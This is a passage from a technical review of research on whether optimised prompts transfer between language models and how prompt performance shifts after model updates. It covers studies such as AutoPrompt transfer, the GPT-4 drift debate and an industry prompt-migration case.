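Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, tested extraction from memory on the 41 LAMA relations with 15 models, including BERT, RoBERTa (a BERT design trained on more text), GPT-2, BART and T5. For each relation, they used AutoPrompt, the gradient-based search described earlier, to find a five-token prompt on one model, then ran it unchanged on the others. They kept only the 25,358 facts whose answers were in every model's vocabulary, so the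 scores are higher than the LAMA scores given earlier.

BERT-base's own prompts scored 50.09% on BERT-base. This is what happened to them on five other models:

| Target model | Hand-written prompts | Moved from BERT-base | Native prompts | Gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.81% | 47.01% | 49.52% | 11.20 | 2.51 |
| RoBERTa-base | 26.36% | 32.31% | 39.63% | 5.95 | 7.32 |
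| T5-large | 28.21% | 32.32% | 42.00% | 4.11 | 9.68 |
| GPT-2 | 7.23% | 4.70% | 11.36% | −2.53 | 6.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 16.98% | 18.34% | 15.42% | 1.36 | −2.92 |

The moved prompts beat the hand-written ones on 12 of the 14 other models but beat the native ones on only three. Two of those three were the largest versions of GPT-2, where AutoPrompt's native prompts were weak, performing worse than the hand-written ones.

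The moved prompts averaged 26.87%, compared with 22.00% for the hand-written prompts and 26.91% for a program that always gives the most common answer for each relation. The moved prompts' average includes BERT-base itself. Without it, the average falls to 25.2%, further below the program's score. The program has an unfair advantage because it takes the most common answers from the test facts. The comparison still matters because AutoPrompt's prompts often work by steering a model toward common answers, which could account for some of the apparent transfer.

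The strange text that AutoPrompt produces is an obvious possible cause of poor transfer. BERT-base's prompt for location, for instance, was "X contrasts slalomgraphers headquartered in Y". The target model may split a made-up word like "slalomgraphers" into different tokens from the ones the search tested.

LPAQA's readable prompts, which come mostly from Wikipedia sentences and paraphrases, kept less of their advantage on other models than AutoPrompt's prompts did. Rakotonirina and colleagues chose the best LPAQA prompts on BERT-large and tested them on the other 14 models. These prompts averaged about 22.7%, compared with 21.0% for hand-written prompts and 27.7% for LPAQA prompts chosen on each model. They therefore kept about a quarter of the possible improvement, whereas AutoPrompt's prompts kept about two fifths. Picking the best of several good English sentences can also fit a prompt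 to one model.

### Tuning on two models at once

AutoPrompt proposes candidate tokens, then tests them to choose the best. Rakotonirina and colleagues used a different model for each step, so that a token had to work for both. Using BERT-base for the first step and T5-large for the second raised the average over all 15 models from 26.87% to 29.48%.

That average includes both of the models used for tuning. On the other 13 models, the mixed prompts scored about 27.4%, compared with 24.7% for prompts tuned on BERT-base alone. The score on GPT-2 more than doubled, from 4.70% to 10.19%. T5-large did better with the mixed prompts (44.51%) than with its own (42.00%). BERT-base dropped from 50.09% to 41.13%, so a team that uses only BERT-base would get worse results by tuning this way.

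The results also depend heavily on which models are paired. BERT-base with GPT-2 Medium averaged 26.99%, hardly better than BERT-base alone. T5-large with GPT-2 Medium averaged 15.98%, worse than the 18.88% that T5-large's prompts achieved alone. The proposing model seems to matter most, because the other model can only select from its proposals. But a model's score with its own prompts poorly predicts how well it will work as a partner. When BERT-base proposed, the correlation between the partner's own score and the mixture's average was only 0.22.

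It is also unclear why the good pair's prompts transferred better. They contained more real English words than BERT-base's (86% compared with 82%), and their performance fell slightly less when the researchers shuffled or deleted tokens. But prompts from the pair of BERT-base and GPT-2 Medium contained even more real words (89%) and transferred no better than those from BERT-base alone.

### Why soft prompts cannot simply be moved

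OptiPrompt, which adjusts embeddings directly, produces soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any words. When each model used its own prompts, OptiPrompt had the best average score, 43.39% compared with 32.62% for AutoPrompt. But unlike text prompts, soft prompts are tied to one model.

An embedding only has meaning relative to the other embeddings in the same model. In a toy model with two numbers per token, "Florence" might be (0.2, 0.9), while in another model, trained separately, it might be (−0.7, 0.1). In the second model, (0.2, 0.9) would be an unrelated point. If the second model used three numbers per token, the pair couldn't be copied into it at all.

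Rakotonirina and colleagues tested whether soft prompts transfer among seven models that all represent each token with 768 numbers. Soft prompts tuned on BERT-base scored 48.25% on BERT-base, 2.27% on RoBERTa-base and 0.01% on GPT-2. The exceptions were distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. Soft prompts tuned on DistilRoBERTa scored 41.04% on RoBERTa-base, close to the 46.17% for prompts tuned on RoBERTa-base itself, probably because DistilRoBERTa's embeddings started out as copies of RoBERTa's.

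Replacing each list of numbers in a soft prompt with the nearest real token produces text that any model can take as input, but this text doesn't work even on the source model, where accuracy fell from 48.26% to 1.21%. Anyone who expects to change models is therefore better off keeping prompts in ordinary text or planning to retrain the soft prompt.

### Chess puzzles: most moves helped a little

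Newer tests use prompt optimisers, programs that search for the prompt that scores best on labelled examples. Most optimisers now use a language model to write the candidate prompts. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers on eight models. The models had to solve chess puzzles from a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. The optimisers started from the prompt "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The researchers tuned the prompts on 559 puzzles and tested them on another 559.

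They then took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it on the other seven, for a total of 49 transfers. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had no improved prompt to transfer. Accuracy rose in 31 cases, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

The prompt that most improved the model it was tuned on was one of the worst at transferring to other models. Tuning raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's accuracy from 26.3% to 33.9% on average, the largest gain in the study, but the prompt tuned on it lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, a much weaker model that picks from the legal moves instead of writing text, raised accuracy on all seven other models, by between 0.18 points (one puzzle) and 3.10 points. With Jev's prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of the puzzles, more than the 16.3% it averaged when its best optimiser tuned prompts on DeepSeek itself.

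Many of these differences could be noise. The seven results for each target model share the same baseline runs, so a baseline that was low by chance would make all seven prompts look good. Four target models had at least one statistically significant improvement, but one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave identical answers in all its baseline runs, so any change on that model counted as significant, however small. The researchers also chose the source prompts by their best single score on the test puzzles, which makes the native gains look larger than they were.

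### Language inference: no average benefit

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) found less transfer on a different task, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study tested 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 400 difficult items. It tuned prompts with GEPA, in which one model answers the questions and another, the reflector, reads the results and rewrites the prompt. Using a prompt tuned on one model with another model lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points compared with the second model's plain prompt.

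By the first measure, moving a tuned prompt to a different model worked slightly worse than not tuning. This may be partly because the search was short, with only 20 steps of 20 items each.

More answers changed than the average shows. The target models gave the same answer with the moved prompt as with the plain one on 90.4% of items, so about 38 of 400 answers changed, for a net loss of only about six correct ones. In a database, that would be about 38 different records. The study did not rerun the plain prompt, so some of these changes may have nothing to do with the prompt.

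Transfer may have been so poor because the same wording affected different items in different models. The researchers gave all the models the same ten tuned prompts and recorded how each prompt changed a model's preference between answers on each item. On average, the shifts in one model explained only about 9% of the variation in another model's shifts. There was therefore little reason to expect a prompt that fixed one model's mistakes to fix another's.

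### Reasoning tasks: the result depends on the task

The prompts that Shi and colleagues moved from DeepSeek-V3 came from their optimiser, GRACE. It revises a prompt using both failed and successful examples, and shortens the prompt when progress stops. The 5.9-point average gain on GPT-4.1 covers very different results on the five tasks:

| Task | Plain prompt | Moved from DeepSeek-V3 | Native prompt | Share of native gain kept |
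|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | 75.0% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 77% |
| Classifying translation errors | 72.9% | 80.7% | 85.0% | 65% |
| Recognising geometric shapes | 43.0% | 52.0% | 94.5% | 17% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 93.7% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.0% | 82.5% | 96.5% | Worse than plain |

On the shapes task, a team that used only the first yardstick would see a seemingly worthwhile gain of nine points and miss the further 42 that a native prompt would have added.

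The same prompts also affected target models differently. The prompt for reasoning about beliefs lowered GPT-4.1's score by 4.5 points but raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 85.3% to 92.0%. On average, Llama gained 7.2 points from the transferred prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't tune prompts on Llama, so it is unknown how far the transferred prompts fall short of prompts tuned on it.

In this study, unlike the chess one, the prompts that worked best on the model they were tuned on also worked best on other models. Prompts from PromptAgent, an older optimiser, averaged 89.4% on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 94.1% for GRACE's, and they gained only 2.1 points on Llama and 2.4 on GPT-4.1. Because the two studies differ, a high score on the source model is by itself weak evidence of whether a prompt will transfer.

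### What happens when a prompt is cut to the minimum

Few-shot prompts are expensive to run because the model processes the examples with every request, so engineers like to shorten them. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) studied whether a prompt shortened on one model still works on another. In its task, which is similar to extraction from text, the model reads two programming requests and must list the constraints in each, such as "returns a new list", with a logical expression that combines them.

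The original prompt was 1,749 characters long. A program repeatedly deleted parts of it and kept a deletion if the model still produced the same constraints for two test inputs. The program did this separately for each of six open-weight models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two temperatures. On average, it removed 65% of the text, mostly ordinary prose and notes on how one request differed from the next. Labels such as "P1" and "C1" were more likely to remain.

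At temperature 0, there were 30 possible transfers from one model to another. The target model gave usable output in 22 of them, and in eight of those 22 it matched the full prompt's results in all ten runs. Accuracy averaged 78% over the 22 usable cases, or about 57% if the eight transfers without usable output count as zero.

The shortest prompts did worst on other models. Llama 3.3 70B needed only about 29 tokens to do the task itself, but other models got less than half the constraints right with its prompt. Qwen2.5 32B's prompt, at about 63 tokens, produced no usable output on any other model. Gemma 2 9B's prompt was longer, at about 90 tokens, and averaged 96.7% on the other five models. Mistral Small 24B's, at about 153 tokens, averaged 88.8%.

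Length alone may not explain this, since the six models also differ in other ways. But Qwen2.5 32B can be compared with itself. At temperature 0.5, the process produced a longer prompt for it, of about 97 tokens, which worked on all five other models and averaged 93.4%.

A likely reason is that different models need different parts of the prompt. If one model would use the right notation anyway, the program deletes the line that demonstrates it, and another model that needs the line then gets the format wrong. It is uncertain whether this holds for longer documents, because the experiment used only one original prompt and two test inputs. Still, teams that may change models have good reason to keep instructions that look redundant.

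### Do prompts move better from small models to large ones?

If prompts transfer well from smaller models to larger ones, a team could tune on a cheap model and use the result on an expensive one. The 2023 results offer some support for this. Prompts tuned on BERT-base fell 2.5 points short on the larger BERT-large, but 14.0 points short on the smaller DistilBERT. Prompts tuned on T5-large fell 19.6 points short on T5-small, where they did worse than hand-written ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that prompts from larger source models tended to lose more when moved to another model, with a correlation of 0.6, but they had no clear explanation.

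Work on newer models suggests the same. In *S2LPP* (2025), Cheng, Li and colleagues report that models of different sizes tend to do well with the same prompts in question answering and language inference, so a small model can help choose a prompt for a large one. This is an easier test than transferring an optimised prompt, because the small model only helps choose from a fixed set of candidates. Lesort and colleagues note that GEPA's developers reported a stronger result, that prompts tuned on a small model beat those that optimisers produced directly on the larger target model. Lesort and colleagues saw this in only a few cases in their own chess experiments.

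*Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It tuned prompts with GEPA, using a cheap model such as GPT-4.1 nano to answer the questions during the search and a strong model as the reflector. It then ran the finished prompts on more expensive models. The four tasks were answering questions that require several facts, checking claims, following detailed instructions and solving math problems.

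Target regret measures how far the cheaply tuned prompt falls short of one tuned on the target model. The cheaply tuned prompt matched or beat the other in 36 of 48 comparisons and scored 2.8% higher on average. Its worst result was about 6% lower. The search cost 5.6 to 14 times less for Claude and GPT targets and 25 to 54 times less for Gemini targets, largely because answering questions uses over 96% of the tokens in a search.

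This is a strong practical result, but it is weaker evidence that prompts improve when they move to a larger model. In the native searches, the target model did both jobs, while the cheap searches usually had a stronger reflector. An additional experiment on following instructions separates the two. The score is the share of instructions that Claude Haiku 4.5 followed with the finished prompt:

| Model answering during the search | Reflector | Score on Haiku 4.5 | Cost of search |
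|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Haiku 4.5 | 39.5% | $1.95 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | $22.17 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.6% | $3.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.0% | $28.52 |

In the main comparison, between the second and third rows, the moved prompt scores 7.5 points higher. When both prompts are tuned with the same reflector, the native prompt scores higher, by 7.6 points with Haiku and 1.4 with Sonnet. Each score averages only three runs, so the 1.4-point difference could be chance. Even if it is, the better reflector accounts for the moved prompt's lead. For a team with a limited budget, the third row is still a better choice than the fourth because it scores nearly as high for about a ninth of the cost.

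Oved and colleagues suggest that a weak answering model forces the reflector to write more explicit prompts. A strong answering model can fill in what a vague prompt leaves unsaid, so the vagueness never causes an error. The prompts tuned with a weak answering model were longer, by a median of 29%, and contained more commands and prohibitions. But they were also tuned with a stronger reflector, so we can't tell from the data which of the two models was responsible.

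The method fails if the cheap model almost never succeeds at the task, because its scores are then too low to distinguish good prompts from bad ones. Tuning also makes little difference to some strong models. On the mathematics problems, an untuned prompt scored within one to four points of every tuned one, so a transferred prompt that matches the native one there is only weak evidence that prompts transfer. The researchers tested only moves to equally or more expensive models, so their results don't show whether prompts moved to cheaper models would have done worse.

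### Do models agree on the best format?

There is little evidence that a prompt layout that works well on one model will also work well on another. In *Mind Your Format* (2024), Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin compared templates for few-shot classification and found that the best ones didn't carry over from one model to another, even within the same family. Sclar and colleagues used their FormatSpread program to search for the best and worst formats, and found only a weak correlation between how well a format worked on one model and on another.

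The best prompt format can change from one model generation to the next. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compared plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML on OpenAI's models. The formats that worked best for GPT-3.5 were often not the best for GPT-4, though GPT-4 was less sensitive to the choice.

The angiography study described earlier shows how this could affect extraction from text. A team that tuned on GPT-OSS and took the higher score would choose the grouped JSON template, which led the flat one by less than half a point. But the grouped template scored 16 F1 points lower than the flat one on Mistral 7B and 19 points lower on MedGemma 4B. When two formats are nearly tied on one model, it makes sense to try both on a second model before choosing.

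### Why do the results conflict?

Studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Chlenski and colleagues found that prompts tuned on another model did slightly worse than untuned prompts, while Oved and colleagues found that they did slightly better than prompts tuned on the target model itself. These results are compatible because, where tuning helps little, a transferred prompt can match one tuned on the target model and still be no better than an untuned prompt.

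Transfer also depends on how similar the models are. Prompts tuned on BERT-base kept 82% of the possible improvement on BERT-large, 45% on RoBERTa-base and 30% on T5-large, but on GPT-2 they did worse than hand-written prompts. BERT-large has the same design and training text as BERT-base, while GPT-2 differs in both. Similarity doesn't fully explain transfer, though, because in the chess study the most widely useful prompt came from Jev, the model that worked least like the others.

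Whether a tuned prompt transfers may depend more on what the tuning added. Some additions describe the task, such as what counts as a correct answer, and any capable model can use them. Others compensate for one model's tendencies. Suppose an optimiser adds two sentences to an extraction prompt: "Use the label 'employer' for teaching posts" and "Return no more than five triples." The first describes the reference data and should help almost any model. The second might help only because the source model returned too many triples, and it would lower recall on a model that already returned too few.

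This distinction would fit the large gains on film recommendation and the poor transfer of heavily shortened prompts, but none of these studies sorted the contents of their prompts this way and tested the parts separately. Researchers could do so by transferring each added sentence to another model separately.

The largest gap in the evidence is that no one has tested whether knowledge-extraction prompts transfer between current models. Rakotonirina and colleagues used one-word answers and models that are now far out of date. Shi and colleagues tuned a prompt for extraction from text, raising DeepSeek-V3's F1 for finding disease names from 0.61 to 0.74, but they moved only their reasoning prompts to other models. Extraction depends unusually heavily on labels and formats. Instructions that state these outright should transfer well, while a prompt that relies on one model's usual choice of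 labels could fail badly under strict matching. Until someone runs that test, a team that changes models should score both the plain prompt and the one tuned on the old model on its own labelled passages. If the records are important enough to justify the extra work, it should also tune a prompt on the new model.

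## Does a prompt still work after the model is updated?

A prompt usually still works after an update, but some answers that were right become wrong, even when the new version is better on average. Occasionally the prompt's accuracy collapses. An update can change what the model knows, how well it does the task, and how it responds to a particular wording. An engineer who sees a lower score needs to know which of these changes caused it, because rewriting the prompt is the obvious fix only if the model now responds differently to the wording.

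### Facts that change between versions

A new version is usually trained on more recent text, so its answers may differ because the world has changed. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 2 7B, whose training text it treats as ending in September 2022. When asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, but Josh Shapiro had taken over in January 2023. A newer model that names Shapiro has improved, but if the answer key dates from 2022, its answer will be scored as a regression, meaning an item marked right before the update and wrong after it.

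A model's confidence is little help in finding outdated facts. Elbadry and colleagues built 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners from dated Wikidata records, and tested how well different methods identified facts that had changed since a model's training ended. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. Existing methods based on correctness, uncertainty and consistency scored between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on six open-weight models. Instructing a model to report only high-confidence facts is therefore unlikely to remove the outdated ones.

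Researchers can compare two versions fairly by using facts that did not change between their training dates. Changed facts are mostly not a problem when the model extracts information from a passage, because the passage supplies the facts.

### Testing two prompts on two versions

To isolate the effect of wording, a team can write a second prompt for the new version and run both prompts on both versions. The numbers in this example are invented:

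| | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 80% | 76% | −4 |
| New prompt | 74% | 86% | +12 |

A team that tested only the old prompt might conclude that the update had made the model worse. But the new prompt gets a higher score from the new version than either prompt got from the old one. A general gain in knowledge or ability should help both prompts about equally, so the difference between the two changes indicates how much the response to wording has shifted:

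wording effect = (76 − 80) − (86 − 74) = −4 − 12 = −16 points

The old prompt scored 6 points higher than the new prompt on the old version, but scores 10 points lower on the new version. If the new prompt had instead fallen from 74% to 70%, both prompts would have lost 4 points and the wording effect would be zero. The old wording would then not be the likely cause of the drop.

This calculation combines four scores, so it is noisier than any one of them. With 200 passages, the standard error is about 3 points for a score near 80% and about 6 points for the wording effect. The error in the wording effect is usually smaller if all four tests use the same passages. The team also has to test the old version before the developer shuts it down.

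### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of an update includes a real test of this kind. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, with or without an instruction to think step by step. These figures come from the latest version of the paper:

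| Model | Instruction to think step by step | March | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 |
| GPT-4 | No | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 49.6% | 76.2% | +26.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 50.5% | 60.4% | +9.9 |

For GPT-4, the wording effect is −24.3 points. The instruction added 24.4 points in March and almost nothing in June, when the model did not follow it and answered only yes or no. Its average reply fell from 638 characters to about 4. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it tended to answer "No" before reasoning, and in June it reasoned first.

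The first version of the paper attracted much more attention because Chen and colleagues reported a fall in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in that test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", while the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A change in the default guess had looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. They argued that the update had changed how the model responded to a given prompt, and that the study had no evidence of a lost ability.

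The latest version of Chen and colleagues' paper includes 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's score still falls by 33 points. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's result because the two tests used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on Chen and colleagues' test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The match may be a coincidence, but it makes the March score weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes.

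The results on a second task are harder to explain by guessing. The models had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range, which are numbers that eventually reach 1 when you repeatedly add up the squares of their digits. After the update, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction, but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. This fits the argument that the update changed the model's behaviour rather than its ability, although proving that the ability survived would require another prompt that restored the accuracy.

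The clearest case of changed behaviour is programming. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks for display in a chat window. Without the extra text, 70% of the June version's programs were correct, compared with 52% of the earlier version's. The new version wrote better code, but a system that ran its replies directly would have failed on most of them. An extraction system that expects bare JSON could fail in the same way.

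An update can also make a failing prompt work by accident. Chen and colleagues tested a program from the LangChain toolkit that searches Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. With GPT-4, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8% after the update. In one example, the March version found the right answer but did not give it in the format the toolkit's prompt required, so the program reported an error. With GPT-3.5, however, the share of exactly correct answers fell by almost 9 percentage points.

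Average scores also didn't show how many individual answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between the March and June versions. Rerunning the survey on the same version changed only 2.8% of answers in March and 7.0% in June, so most of the changes came from the update.

Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes matter in practice, since knowing that a different prompt might work is little help to a user whose prompt has stopped working. Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it is hard to tell whether the models were getting better or worse in general.

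### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Chen and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that an update is more likely to disrupt features of the output that the prompt didn't specify. Developers often stop adding instructions once a model's output looks right, but some of what they like may be a default that the next version doesn't share.

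The researchers collected 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. The requirements came from published prompts, a language model's suggestions and an analysis of errors, and at least one of three human annotators had to consider each one important. Each prompt stated 10 of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts for that task. A program or a language model then checked each reply against all 20. In a sample, the language model's verdicts agreed with human ones 95.6% of the time.

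One study tested updates among three snapshots of GPT-4o from 2024 and among Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 70B. For each update, it compared how often replies to a prompt met a given requirement before and after. Most of these rates stayed within one percentage point or improved, but 22.9% fell. When the prompt left a requirement out, the rate fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases, almost twice as often as when the prompt stated it. Between the May and August snapshots of GPT-4o, for example, replies became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

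The overall figure of 22.9% probably includes some noise. Each task had at most 200 test inputs, so one or two replies could change a rate by a percentage point. Drops of more than 20 points are much harder to attribute to chance.

An engineer can't fix this by listing every possible requirement. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19, the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. Many requirements also didn't need to be stated, because in 41.1% of cases the models met a requirement at least 98% of the time when the prompt left it out. They did this most often for formatting and least often for requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about bad weather.

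None of the three tasks was extraction, but extraction prompts leave similar gaps. If a prompt doesn't explain what to do with a missing value, one model version may write null and the next may supply a likely value from memory. The rule for missing values is a conditional requirement, so it is probably worth stating even if the current version already handles them correctly.

### How the prompt affects which answers survive

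The same update can affect two prompts for the same task very differently. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied models that grade how well a passage answers a search query, from 0 to 3. They ran two published prompts, unchanged, on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. One, UMBRELA, gives the model some guidance and then asks directly for a grade. The other, EXAM, first turns the query into exam questions. The model then rates how well the passage answers each question, and these ratings determine the grade. Yu and colleagues used the same exam questions for all versions in a model family.

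In this table, agreement is the share of grades that exactly matched the human ones, averaged over two test collections. The last column is the share of all grades that were right before the update and wrong after it:

| Update | Prompt | Agreement before | Agreement after | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | UMBRELA | 43.5% | 50.5% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | EXAM | 48.8% | 53.2% | 11.5% |
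| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | UMBRELA | 58.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | EXAM | 44.7% | 48.3% | 11.5% |

The Gemini update improved the average with both prompts, but about a tenth of the previously correct grades became wrong with UMBRELA and almost a quarter with EXAM. EXAM was safer in the GPT update, where UMBRELA lost nearly half of its correct grades. (The paper describes 28.0% as the share of correct grades lost, but a loss that small could not lower agreement by 21 points.) A team can't tell from a single update which of these prompts is more stable.

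Yu and colleagues suggest that EXAM's many steps make it fragile in small updates, because a change in one step can alter the final grade. In a large update, the same steps may keep the model closer to the task. They did not test this explanation, and because the two methods differ in much more than wording, the results don't show how much a simple rephrasing would matter.

To look for causes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of old and new Gemini versions wherever a regression occurred. With UMBRELA, the most common diagnosis (31.3%) was that the new version gave too much weight to one keyword or detail. With EXAM, common diagnoses were that the new version gave a zero to slightly relevant passages (33.3%) or chose a grade that contradicted its own reasoning (18.3%). People checked 50 of these diagnoses and found them reasonable. The diagnoses remain uncertain because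 a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the grade.

Newer versions were not consistently better. With EXAM on the 2019 collection, agreement fell from 47.9% for Qwen2.5 7B to 15.2% for Qwen3 8B, then rose to 56.4% for Qwen3.5 9B. Minor updates caused the smallest changes. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, both released in 2026, only 2.3% of grades regressed with UMBRELA.

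Some of that 2.3% could be ordinary variation between runs. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini models three times on one collection, and average agreement varied by less than 0.1 points. But individual grades can change even when the average barely does, so the 2.3% should be compared with how many correct grades become wrong when the same version is run again.

### Can a signal predict which answers will regress?

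If a program could identify the likely regressions, a person could check only those answers, or the program could send those items to the old version. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this idea in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. They used multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming tasks to study updates of open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one regression, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

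The researchers compared several signals. The simplest is the new version's confidence in its answer. Others measure how far the two versions disagree. For example, likelihood drift takes the old version's answer and compares how probable each version finds it:

drift = average log P_old(token) − average log P_new(token)

If the two averages are −0.2 and −0.9, the drift is 0.7, so the new version assigns each token about half the probability that the old one did, on average. A large drift might be a sign that the update has moved the model away from a correct answer.

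The best signal depended on the task and the update. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one. The programming results are especially uncertain because each update produced only 10 to 17 regressions on one of the two benchmarks.

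The tasks did not include extraction, so a team would have to test which signal works on its own documents. Many of these signals also require access to the model's internals and to both versions at once. A team can return every item to the old version without any signal, but this can do more harm than the update. In the relevance study, moving from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.7% of grades with UMBRELA, while moving back would have lost 21.8%.

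### How Tursio repaired its prompts

A case from industry comes closer to extraction from text. Tursio sells software that turns questions in ordinary English into database queries, using a model to extract filters from the question, such as a date range or a customer's gender. In *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tripathi, Nema and colleagues report how the company's prompts performed on other models when OpenAI scheduled the one they used, GPT-4-32k, for shutdown. The old prompts passed every test in the company's suite on GPT-4-32k, 98% of the tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

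Failure rates of 2% and 2.7% matter because each question triggers an average of 33 calls to a model, and one wrong filter can spoil the result. Both new models invented column names and sometimes left out filters that the question only implied. GPT-4.1 often failed to sort results by date when a question was about a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview also broke the required format, for instance by adding messages that the software couldn't read.

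The old prompt for extracting filters, in simplified form, told the model to use underscores in column names and not to put the names in quotation marks, and gave some examples. The new one specifies the exact output format and tells the model to infer columns that the question only implies, copy values as closely as possible from the question, and return an empty list if there are no filters. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1, which Tripathi and colleagues quote, warns that the model follows instructions more closely than earlier models and infers fewer unstated rules. Their fix was therefore largely to state the rules that GPT-4-32k had inferred on its own.

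With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. This shows that the failures were repairable, but the score probably overstates how well the new prompts work, since the company revises prompts until the tests pass. Tripathi and colleagues report no results for the new prompts on the old model, GPT-4-32k, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. It would be hard to measure with this test suite anyway, because the old prompts already had a perfect score on that model, leaving no room for improvement.

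The company then assembled 110 further questions from customers' workloads to prepare for later updates. Some are deliberately hard, such as questions with implied filters that earlier model changes had broken. A new model must pass these first, with revised prompts where necessary, and then the regular suite.

### What developers tell users to change

Developers now warn that old prompts may need revision. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family, "not a drop-in replacement" for earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends against carrying over every old instruction. Older prompts often spell out the process in detail because earlier models needed the help, but that detail can make GPT-5.5's answers worse.

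For the newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to instructions anywhere in its context, including those in files a team may have forgotten. It advises checking those files for conflicts and stating which instructions take priority. It also says the model is more likely to ask for clarification and tends to use lists, tables and other formatting. Either tendency could disrupt an extraction program that processes thousands of passages unattended, so the prompt should specify the output format and what to do when something is unclear.

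Requests to a GPT-6 model also can't set a temperature or ask for token probabilities when the model uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra always does. In those cases, a team can't set the temperature to 0 to make its output more repeatable, or use methods that need token probabilities, such as contextual calibration.

Developers used to write the beginning of Claude's answer themselves, for example an opening bracket, to make it continue in JSON. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, requests that do this have returned an error since the Claude 4.6 models. Anthropic recommends its structured-output feature instead, or a fixed list of labels for classification.

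The guide also tells users to tone down forceful wording. Instructions such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool" compensated for older models that used tools too rarely, and can make Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use them too often. Similarly, an instruction to avoid heavy formatting can remove useful structure from the answers of Claude Fable 5.1, which already formats less. Instructions that correct one version's tendencies seem least likely to transfer between models. Anthropic advises testing any technique measured on one model before using it on another.

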